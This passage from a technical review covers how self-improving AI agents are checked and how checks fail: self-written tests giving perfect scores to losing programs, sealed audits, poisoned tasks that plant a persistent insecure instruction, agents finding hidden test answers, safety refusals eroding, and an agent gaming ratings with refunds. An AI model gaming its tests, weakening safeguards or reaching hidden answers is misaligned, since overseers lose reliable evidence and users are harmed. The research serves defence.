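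Wu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that extreme results, correlated trials or drift would leave their certificates "valid but conservative". That was too optimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent results within a known range. The more careful 2026 revision requires developers to recheck the assumptions whenever they change the kind of observations they collect. ZayxShawn likewise notes that PACE depends on what its test set covers. Sengupta's gate can keep the old version when the evidence is unclear, but in the example the evidence for a higher average may be clear. If a developer already knows that deleting records would be a disaster, withholding permission to delete them is more reliable than looking for deletions in test results.

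## When a system writes the tests it must pass

A statistical gate limits mistakes about a test score but does not check whether the test is sound. Many self-improving agents write their own tests, because nobody can rewrite a full specification after every edit. Such an agent controls both the program and the evidence that the program has improved.

### Perfect marks for losing programs

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, measured how well scores from self-written tests predict real performance. They had seven language models write programs that play Atari video games. Each run started with a weak program and a set of tests, and lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model read the current code and test results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. The tests gave the program a self-score between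 0 and 1. The models' weights stayed fixed, so anything they learned had to be in the code.

A hidden evaluation recorded each final program's true score, averaged over 30 complete games. The models never saw this evaluation, and it did not influence the runs. It also changed how the games responded, for example by sometimes repeating an action.

| Game | Random play | Human | GPT-5.5, true score | GPT-5.5, self-score | Best of the seven models, true score |
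|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 | 19.1 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 | −16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 | 1.00 | 310.0 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 110.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 | 1.00 | 1,572.3 |

GPT-5.5's tests gave it full marks in every game. In Pong, its program lost every point, and in Seaquest it scored nothing at all. Across all seven models and five games, no self-score was below 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 results were worse than random play. (Six of those 15 were Pong programs at −21, only just below the random score.)

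Some models never found a useful strategy, and others found one and then lost it. In one unprotected Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-score stayed near 1.00. A self-score can stay high without deliberate cheating, because a model that misunderstands how the ball bounces will probably write the same misunderstanding into its tests.

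Bad tests may not explain the whole gap, because the models had no way to prepare for the altered game behaviour. The comparison is still a reasonable model of deployment, since real users also do things that developers didn't prepare for.

### How the sealed acceptance loop works

Guo and colleagues' remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). It lets the agent keep writing tests for its own use but bases the final decision on a sealed test, one that the agent can neither write, see nor alter. They call this test the audit. One round works as follows:

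1. The agent submits a new program and new tests. If they fail basic validity checks, the system keeps the old version and answers "reject".
2. The agent's tests score the new program. The system logs this self-score for the researchers and ignores it when deciding.
3. The audit runs the current program and the new one on a fixed set of hidden games, which gives average scores *b* and *c*.
4. The system calculates how large a drop it will tolerate: δ = max(δ_min, ρ|*b*|), where δ_min is a fixed minimum and ρ is a fraction of the current score.
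5. If *c* ≥ *b* − δ, the new program and tests replace the old ones. Otherwise the system restores both the old program and the old tests.
6. The agent receives one bit of information, "accept" or "reject". It never learns the audit scores, the games or the tolerance.

If ρ were 10% and δ_min were 1, any program that scored at least 12.6 on the audit could replace one that scored 14. The audit is ordinary code that plays the games and counts points, without a language model or person as judge. Its games are separate from the agent's tests and the final evaluation.

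If the agent chose the audit's games, it could choose easy ones, and if it saw them, it could tailor its program to them. If it received numerical scores, it could optimise for them over several rounds. Without rollback, the system would detect a decline but keep the worse program.

Small tolerated losses can add up in SEAL, as in TRUST, because it compares each candidate with the current version rather than the best one so far. Ten accepted changes that each used the full 10% allowance would lower the audit score by about 65%. SEAL also has no error budget like the one e-value gates use, so it gives no guarantee about how often it errs.

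### Six conditions compared

Guo and colleagues tested SEAL against five alternatives in Breakout. The first had no protection. The second, a "monotone" rule, let the agent strengthen its tests but never weaken them. The third, a "discriminative" rule, required each program to beat a trivial baseline. The fourth used the agent's own tests as the gate and rolled back after a rejection. The fifth used SEAL's audit but revealed its numerical scores. The table gives the average true score of three runs, plus or minus half the difference between the best and worst run.

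| Model | No protection | Monotone | Discriminative | Own tests with rollback | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
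| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models did better with SEAL than without protection. If SEAL made no difference, the chance of six improvements out of six would be 1 in 64. The size of each improvement is much less certain. Doubao's average under SEAL is the highest in the table, but its runs differed so widely that the worst of the three must have scored below 18, less than its unprotected average.

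Under each of the two rules about writing better tests, four of the six models did worse than with no protection. An agent can comply with the monotone rule by adding strict tests for situations that rarely arise. A program can also easily beat a trivial baseline while playing worse than its predecessor.

Revealing the audit scores made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and lowered the average for the other five. The drop was large for Doubao and GPT-5.5 but small for Gemini. Keeping the scores hidden probably helps, though three runs per condition are too few to show how much.

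It is harder to tell how much of SEAL's benefit comes from the hidden audit and how much from rollback. The conditions in the table did not all have the same number of proposals, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on four models with equal numbers. The average true score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the agent's own tests and rollback, and 15.4 with SEAL. Self-written tests with rollback thus achieved about 80% of SEAL's gain. In the main experiment, however, SEAL beat that setup by 16.6 points for Gemini and 8 for GPT-5.5. The evidence that rollback helps is stronger than the evidence that the test must be hidden.

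In 12 comparisons across three other games, SEAL raised the average true score in nine, made no difference in two and lowered it slightly in one. GPT-5.5's score in Space Invaders rose from 272 to 640. Both ties were in Pong, where the two programs scored −21 with or without SEAL, because a gate can preserve a good strategy only after the agent has found one.

A longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed that the audit can be wrong. SEAL accepted two early versions. The second raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later versions and so kept the worse version for the rest of the run.

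### A limit on what any gate can infer

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on a gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a harmless change, and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. The limit depends on how different the evidence looks for harmless and harmful changes.

Any possible observation, such as "all tests pass", has one probability after a harmless change and another after a harmful one. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any observation or combination of observations. If TV is 0, the evidence looks the same in both cases. If it is 1, the evidence separates them perfectly. The limit is

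α + β ≥ 1 − TV

The gate rejects harmful changes with probability 1 − β and harmless ones with probability α. Its decision depends only on the evidence, so the difference between these probabilities, 1 − β − α, cannot exceed TV.

Suppose all tests pass after 95% of harmless changes and 75% of harmful ones, and no other observation separates the two cases better. The total variation distance (TV) between the cases is then 0.2. A gate that requires every test to pass will reject 5% of harmless changes and accept 75% of harmful ones, so its two error rates add up to 80%. A different rule can trade one kind of error for the other, but it cannot bring the sum below 80%, so at least one of the rates must be 40% or more.

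The inequality holds for any gate and any evidence, including a hidden audit, and it leaves open how large TV is in practice. TV could be close to 1 if an agent wrote thorough tests, so the inequality does not show that self-written tests are useless. Guo and colleagues state that the limit doesn't prove that SEAL is the smallest or only solution, and that an extra signal helps only if it reveals differences that matter in deployment.

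The case against self-written tests therefore rests on experiments. In the 35 unprotected results, a gate that required a self-score of at least 0.90 would have rejected 6 of the 20 that beat random play (30%) and accepted 13 of the 15 that did not (87%). These error rates add up to more than 100%, so the gate would have done worse than a coin toss. However, the agent can see much more than its self-score, and a gate that used all of that information might do better.

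### When the reviewer deteriorates with the writer

Pu and colleagues warn that acceptance scores can rise as correctness falls. Their warning comes from *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), a study of four code-writing models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote code, a filter selected 5,000 samples, and the researchers trained the model on them.

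One filter favoured code with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a piece of text. For the smallest model, SantaCoder, the share of code that passed rose from 16.7% in the first round to 23.5% in the fifth. Its success rate on a set of basic Python problems was 29.4% before any of this training, 14.3% in the first round and 3.2% in the fifth.

Song and colleagues prove that such a filter can become equivalent to no filter. If every program the model is likely to write for a task has the same chance of passing, the accepted programs are a random sample of what the model writes. Training on them has the same effect as training on unfiltered output, even if the filter rejects three programs out of four.

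Every model ended below its starting point under every filter tested, so the study does not show that outside filters prevent the decline. For Qwen2.5-Coder, accepting only code that compiles raised the share of accepted code that ran from about a third to 90%, but the model's success rate on HumanEval+, a harder set of problems, fell from 37.2% to 9.8%. It ended slightly higher, at 12.2%, when it filtered its own code by rating it "good" or "bad". This self-rating filter gave the best final HumanEval+ result for three of the four models. Mixing in 5% of fresh, verified code did not stop the decline either.

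A compiler is outside the model's control, but it checks only whether code is valid, and valid code can still give wrong answers. The filters also selected training examples without comparing the retrained model with its predecessor. SantaCoder originally solved 17.1% of HumanEval+, but after one round it solved at most 11.0% under any filter. A gate like SEAL that tested the retrained model on hidden problems of this kind would have kept the original.

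### Making an outside test more sensitive

An outside test also has to detect damage. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how often software tests do this. Its method, TeSearch, has a language model write many sets of tests for a piece of code and searches for a small set that detects as many faults as possible. To measure detection, it plants small faults in copies of the code, such as a changed default value, and counts how many the tests catch.

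They tried it on eight parts of mini-swe-agent, an open-source coding agent. GPT-5.4 wrote 64 revisions of each part, some meant to preserve its behaviour and others to change it harmfully. After two people checked them, 470 revisions remained.

| Tests | Behaviour-changing revisions rejected (of 217) | Harmless revisions rejected (of 253) | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own tests | 25.3% | 0% | 5.9 seconds |
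| TeSearch | 59.9% | 4.0% | 3.5 seconds |

The two error rates add up to 74.7% for the project's own tests and 44.1% for TeSearch. By Guo and colleagues' inequality, TV on this sample must then be at least 0.25 for the evidence from the project's tests and 0.56 for the evidence from TeSearch. The improvement was greatest in the part that reads commands from the model's text, where the existing tests were weakest and the detection rate rose from 4% to 56%.

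TeSearch still missed two harmful revisions in five, so if an agent made ten, about four would pass on average. It also cannot show whether a change is an improvement. Cheng and colleagues generated the tests once from the unmodified code, so the tests define existing behaviour as correct. If the original code contained a bug and a test recorded its effect as the expected result, the gate would reject the repair. These tests are therefore more useful for catching accidental damage than for judging improvement, and should be used alongside another test that measures progress.

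### Who maintains a sealed test

Guo and colleagues' audit needed no maintenance, because the rules of Breakout don't change and the game keeps score. A bookkeeping agent would be harder to audit. If the government changed a tax rate, a sealed test with the old rate would reject a correct update. If users began asking the agent to run payrolls, the test would have no payroll cases, so it would miss any change that broke payroll.

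Software developers already have this problem. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* that tests must change with the code to remain effective, and their benchmark measures whether coding agents can find the tests that need changing. An agent that decided what to change in its own sealed test would regain control over the evidence, so someone else has to decide.

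The developer's staff know the tasks best, but they have a stake in getting updates approved, and some developers use their own models as raters. An outside body would be more independent, but it would need a steady supply of recent tasks, which may contain users' private data. A second language model would be cheaper than either but could make the same mistakes as the first. The developer could supply a large pool of recent tasks, and an outside body could choose among them, check the answers and run the test.

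SEAL's procedure suits a changing test because it rescores both versions in every round. The maintainer can replace cases between rounds, and the next comparison will still be fair. Pu and colleagues likewise note that rescoring earlier candidates makes results comparable after the criteria change, but that someone must also validate the new criteria. A series of fair comparisons on different tests would not show whether the system had declined since the first round. To check that, the maintainer would need to keep old versions and rerun them.

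### How long a sealed test stays secret

Each answer from SEAL reveals at most one bit about the audit. Over ten rounds, there are only 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so an agent can learn little. But an agent that proposed a change every hour would receive 8,760 answers in a year, and could use them to work out what the test covers. For example, the bookkeeping agent could submit a version that mishandles invoices in foreign currencies. If the gate accepted it, the agent would learn that the test contained few or no such invoices, and the faulty version would be in service.

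Reusing test questions can also inflate scores without deliberate probing. Even if the agent never sees the questions, selection favours changes that happen to suit them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured how far the final program's test score exceeded its real performance. The excess was 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop kept reusing 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points with 256. These figures suggest that a small sealed test needs replacing sooner than a large one, though they don't establish how many times either can safely be used.

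*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends hiding some data from anything that proposes changes, and planting test cases where passing suggests cheating. For example, the maintainer could put a deliberately wrong answer in the answer key. A system that gave that exact answer would probably have seen the key.

Even if a test stays secret, a system's score on it can keep rising while the system loses abilities. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for tests with a time limit. Suppose a program can solve 20 tasks, but all too slowly to count, so its score is 0. Each change lets it solve one task within the limit but leaves it unable to solve another. After ten changes, its score is 10, but it can solve only 10 tasks. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so the maintainer could run one occasionally. It is still an open problem how fast the decline can grow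 when the system adapts to the schedule of those longer tests.

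## Defects that later versions inherit

If an acceptance gate lets a faulty change through, every later version inherits the fault. Later tests may never cover it, because they check for new improvements, not old mistakes. Researchers have produced such faults in self-editing coding agents and tried to remove them.

### An archive of self-edited agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent. The agent consists of a language model with frozen weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Everything around the model is Python code that the agent can change. One round works as follows:

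1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores and few offspring raise an agent's chance of selection, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. A fixed procedure turns the logs of the parent's test attempts into a proposal for one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

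An agent that scores lower than its parent can therefore enter the archive. Zhang and colleagues wanted this because a worse version sometimes leads to a better one. Two ancestors of their best agent scored below their own parents, and a rule requiring improvement at every step would have rejected both.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. Its score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Typical edits let the agent view part of a file instead of the whole file, or make several attempts and choose the best. The edits also helped when Zhang and colleagues put a different language model inside the agent. In a comparison where the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off.

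### An updater that can edit itself

In the DGM, an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself, because editing itself is a programming task. Most other skills don't carry over this way. An agent that learned to write better poems, for example, would be no better at changing its own code. The DGM also uses a fixed procedure, designed for coding, to propose features.

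*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the updater in a single program, all of which the updater can rewrite. The rules for selecting parents and scoring agents stayed fixed in the main experiments. The updater added a tool for tracking scores across versions and a memory for its conclusions. In one entry, it recorded that an edit had made the agent accept 94% of the research papers it reviewed, and it then planned a correction.

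The table gives median scores on hidden test tasks from five runs of 100 rounds, with 95% intervals. In the fixed condition, the original updater made every edit.

| Task | Initial agent | Fixed updater | Editable updater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

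The initial agent's score of zero exaggerates the gain on the first task. Its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning the right format. On Polyglot, where the DGM's fixed procedure suits the task, the editable updater did about as well as the DGM.

A second experiment is better evidence that the updater had improved. Zhang and colleagues took updaters that had evolved on these two tasks, froze them, and gave each 50 rounds to improve an agent at a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all of the benefit came from the updater. The median gain was 0 with the original updater and agent, 0.62 when only the updater was evolved, and 0.10 when only the agent was evolved.

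The benefit of starting from an evolved agent may be mostly a head start. When the whole system could keep editing itself for 200 rounds, it reached 0.61 starting from the original agent and 0.64 starting from an evolved one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### An insecure instruction that persisted

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described an attack on a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. His altered compiler inserted a hidden flaw into a login program. It also reinserted the alteration whenever it compiled a new copy of itself, so compiling from clean source code would still produce a corrupted compiler.

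*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tests whether self-editing coding agents have a similar weakness. The attacker cannot directly modify the agent or its language model, but can supply the tasks the agent uses to improve itself, for example by publishing a benchmark that someone else adopts.

The researchers wrote a small set of programming tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off a routine security check on internet connections. A clean set was the same except that the check caused no problem. After an agent had evolved on one of the sets, they gave it three attempts at each of ten ordinary tasks that didn't require switching the check off. They tested Hyperagents, the DGM, and SICA, the 2025 agent that edits its own code.

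| System | Language model | Insecure answers out of 30, after contaminated tasks | Insecure answers out of 30, after clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 (two runs) | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | not reported |
| DGM, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| DGM, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
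| DGM, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | not reported |

In Hyperagents, the updater had added a standing instruction to switch the check off by the third round in one run and the second in the other. The instruction also affected larger tasks in which the connection was a minor detail, and all 15 answers from each contaminated Hyperagents agent were insecure. The programs otherwise did what the tasks asked, so they would have passed a test of whether they worked.

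Roesner and Kohno then let one contaminated agent from each system continue to evolve without the contaminated tasks. After five more rounds on clean tasks, the Hyperagents agent still gave 30 insecure answers out of 30. It did the same after five rounds on a general secure-programming benchmark, to which they had added a task about the missing check. Only tasks designed to penalise this flaw made a difference. With those, Hyperagents deleted the instruction and gave no insecure answers. SICA also gave none, but it kept a conditional version of the instruction. The DGM wrote a second, secure tool but left the insecure one in place, and 8 of its 30 answers were still insecure.

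The instruction persisted for a simpler reason than the backdoor in Thompson's compiler, which the compiler reinserted whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Here, the instruction did not lower scores on clean tasks, so nothing prompted the updater to delete it. The same would hold for any fault that the current tests do not penalise, whether or not an attacker planted it.

The instruction was in plain language, so a careful reader could have found it. SICA's panel of three language-model reviewers examines every proposed edit, but it let the instruction through. In the runs with Qwen, all three reviewers endorsed switching the check off everywhere. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the updater called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed to soften it, but the panel asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed. Roesner and Kohno later added a reviewer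 that could veto insecure edits. It approved the first such edit, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and blocked the next.

The results show that the attack is possible, but not how likely it is in practice. Each condition had at most two runs. Every task in the contaminated set pushed in the same direction, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few such tasks among many ordinary ones would have the same effect. The original DGM resisted the attack because its instructions tell it to propose general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, and the attack worked only after Roesner and Kohno rewrote those instructions. An attempt to plant a hidden backdoor mostly failed, but another kind of security flaw led to insecure answers in 35 of 48 cases for Hyperagents and 15 of 48 for SICA.

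Roesner and Kohno also found that a test in Hyperagents was less secure than its designers believed. Hyperagents kept the hidden tests and model answers out of the agent's working folder but left them in the project's stored history, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them. The older models in the original experiments may never have looked there. Roesner and Kohno closed the leak before their main Hyperagents runs and reported it to the developers. An assessor has to recheck whether a system can reach the hidden tests and answers as it improves, because a more capable version may find what an earlier one missed.

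### Safety lost through ordinary experience

Agents can also develop lasting faults without being attacked. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured the safety of agents before and after they had learned from their own work. The table shows how two of these agents responded to requests for harmful code.

| What the agent changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
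| Its memory, over three rounds of repairing software | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Its workflow, over 20 rounds of programming exercises | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In both cases the language model's weights stayed the same, and the agents had practised on ordinary programming tasks. The second agent's new workflow, which looks innocuous, makes three independent attempts at a task and combines them into one answer. The combining step tends to favour the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request is often the most harmful one.

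The decline can be gradual or sudden. Models that retrained themselves on tasks they had generated became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. Shao and colleagues tested a simulated customer-service agent every ten rounds and found that it stayed stable, then deteriorated abruptly at round 60. Its logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and that it then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. An assessor who tested it at round 50 would have had no warning. Each of these tests used only ten questions, so the timing is clearer than the exact rates.

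The remedies helped only partly. Shao and colleagues told the first agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its starting level.

These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, but later work describes similar problems. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that some agents that learn through a written memory engaged in reward hacking, meaning they learned to raise their scores without doing what the task intends. It adds that people can read such a memory to see what the agent has learned. Pu and colleagues list accumulated experience, even when harmless, among the things that can weaken safety. But Roesner and Kohno cite experiments by Shi and colleagues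 in which even limited supervision by simulated humans substantially reduced the loss.

*Masked Erosion* (2026) examines another way to reach the same result, in which acceptance gates approve edits that remove redundant safeguards. Suppose an agent has two separate checks that each stop it from deleting a customer's files. Removing one changes no test result because the other still works, so a gate that looks only at results will accept the edit. Some rounds later, an edit that weakens the second check allows the deletion. An assessor who examined only that last edit would not see why it was so harmful.

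### Tracing and removing an inherited fault

An assessor who finds a fault in version 40 needs to know where it came from. The DGM's archive records each agent's parent and the changes to its code. The logs from the Hyperagents experiments also contain the prompts, tool calls, failures and test results. To trace contamination of the kind Roesner and Kohno studied, the record has to link each change to the evidence that prompted it. Suppose version 40 descends from version 12, which adopted an insecure instruction after failing tasks from a benchmark. If the assessor later learns that the benchmark was contaminated, the links identify version 12, all its descendants, and every other edit that the same tasks prompted. Without the links, the assessor would have to search every version for a fault without knowing what it looked like.

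An assessor who reads every edit in a complete record can still miss a defect. In SICA's run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new instruction called for a way to switch off the security check "when needed", which a reviewer might reasonably accept. The agent then switched it off every time. Only a test of the resulting agent on tasks unrelated to the edit would have revealed this. Some developers already consider descendants when they measure ability. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor of the DGM, guides its search with a measure defined over a clade, which is an agent together with all its descendants. An assessor could judge safety the same way, and count an edit as safe only if the edited agent and all its descendants are safe.

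Removing a fault is harder than finding it. If the developer restores the last version before the fault, all later improvements are lost. Deleting only the faulty instruction keeps the improvements, but it may also leave behind anything the agent built while following that instruction, such as tools, memories, examples for future training and programs that users are already running. The DGM's insecure tool, for example, remained in place after a repair.

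The most thorough method is to go back to the last clean version and repeat the later improvement with clean tasks. If a fault entered the DGM in round 20 of 80, repeating the remaining 60 rounds would take about ten days at its usual pace. That is practical for a research system but perhaps not for a product that changes every hour. The developer would still have to deal separately with whatever the faulty versions had already delivered. Little is known about how well any of these repairs last. Pu and colleagues cite another survey that found little evidence on repairs across successors, particularly in systems that resume changing themselves after a repair.

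Developers can also prevent later versions from inheriting changes to some parts of a system. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), the surrounding program restores the agent's values and safety rules to their original text in every round. This stops the rules from drifting and would have removed an insecure instruction written among them, but not one that the agent had stored in its code or notes.

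### Comparing an old updater with a new one

When the updater changes, its past record becomes weak evidence about its future edits, so the assessor needs new evidence. Comparing progress before and after the change can mislead. Suppose the old updater raised a coding agent's score from 30% to 40% in 50 rounds, and the revised one raised it from 40% to 46% in the next 50. The revised updater looks worse, but the remaining tasks may have been harder.

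The paired-continuation test avoids this problem. The old and revised updaters continue from the same state with equal resources, and what they produce gets the same outside evaluation. Pu and colleagues require this comparison for any claim that an updater has improved.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher makes five such pairs from an agent that scores 40%. After 50 rounds, each agent takes a hidden programming test and solves 100 ordinary tasks, and an assessor checks the solutions to those tasks for security flaws.

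| Pair | Score, old updater | Score, revised updater | Insecure answers, old updater | Insecure answers, revised updater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 46% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 43% | 46% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 42% | 49% | 1 | 96 |
| 4 | 43% | 42% | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 41% | 47% | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 42% | 46% | 1 | 20 |

The revised updater is 4 points better on average and wins four of the five pairs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the two updaters were equally good, the revised one would still win four or more pairs about 19% of the time.

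The security results are more serious. The five agents average 20 insecure answers, but none of them is close to that figure. Four are about as secure as those from the old updater, and the fifth has acquired an insecure practice that affects nearly everything it writes. This fifth agent also has the highest score, so a developer who chose by score alone would deploy it.

A fault of this kind enters once and then affects almost every answer, so the number of separate continuations matters more than the number of answers. If the revised updater develops such a fault in one continuation out of 20, there is a 77% chance that none of five continuations will have it, however many tasks each agent solves. By the 3/*n* rule, about 60 continuations without the fault would be needed to support the claim that its rate is below 5%. The same reasoning applies to Roesner and Kohno's experiment, in which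 60 insecure answers from Hyperagents came from only two runs.

Whether two updaters get equal resources also depends on whether training is counted. Pu and colleagues separate the effect of the new updater from the total resources needed to obtain it. If training the revised updater took as many resources as one whole continuation, the pairs above would still show whether it makes better edits from now on. To find out whether the training was worthwhile, the researcher would have to give the old updater twice the budget and compare again. The evaluation of Evo², a 2026 system that trains its updater, isolated the updater's effect by comparing trained and untrained updaters with everything else fixed, but its comparison of resource use left out the training.

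The Hyperagents experiment on mathematics grading comes close to a paired continuation. It started both updaters from the same agent, gave them the same number of rounds and used a hidden test, but it measured only how well the agents graded. This fits the imbalance Pu and colleagues found in such studies between measurements of ability and safety. Another team later measured security, but only for agents that had evolved on its own tasks. Adding a safety test to a paired continuation should take little work compared with the continuation itself, since the agents already exist.

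## How medical and aviation regulators handle systems that change

Medical and aviation regulators dealt with changing or hard-to-verify components long before self-editing agents existed. US medical regulators can approve a plan for future changes together with the product. Aviation engineers can leave a complicated component unverified and add a simple, verified monitor that takes control before an accident becomes unavoidable.

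### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer generally has to file a new submission before making a significant change. This approach suits a hip implant better than diagnostic software that could improve with every batch of patient data.

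In 2019 FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, dates the first such plans to 2020. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer does not need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA has authorised. FDA may attach conditions, such as performance requirements for each change and a requirement to give notice if the device stops working as intended.

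The guidance now in force is the August 2025 edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It is advice, not law, and recommends the same three parts that FDA's December 2024 edition set out in detail:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance each should achieve.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and it fixes the acceptance criteria in advance.
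3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests and safeguards will control the risks.

If a manufacturer planned to add lung function as an input to software that reads chest scans, it might note in the impact assessment that some patients have no lung-function measurement on record. The plan could then keep the old scan-only model for those patients.

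The 2024 edition covers both devices that people update by hand and devices that install changes automatically, which FDA calls "continuous learning". A device could therefore retrain itself under an approved protocol, but FDA must authorise any change to the plan itself, including a new protocol. In Pu and colleagues' terms, the top-level update procedure stays fixed.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. The plan sets limits on specific changes and their test results, so FDA can enforce it without measuring general ability, which enforcing the AIWS capability ceiling would require.

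Section 515C also prevents one way that small losses could accumulate. Many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version that FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan, so a competitor cannot use a version that has since deteriorated as its standard.

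### One device through an update

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The disease is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related conditions, and when scans are inconclusive, doctors may need to remove a lung sample surgically, which can be fatal. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, together with a change plan.

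In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the update to version 2 of Fibresolve. Their affiliations include IMVARIA, which makes the software. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software falls back to version 1.

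The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software rules out.

| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| | Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| 137 with thin-slice diagnostic scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% | 57.5% |
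| | Specificity | 82.5% | 84.5% |

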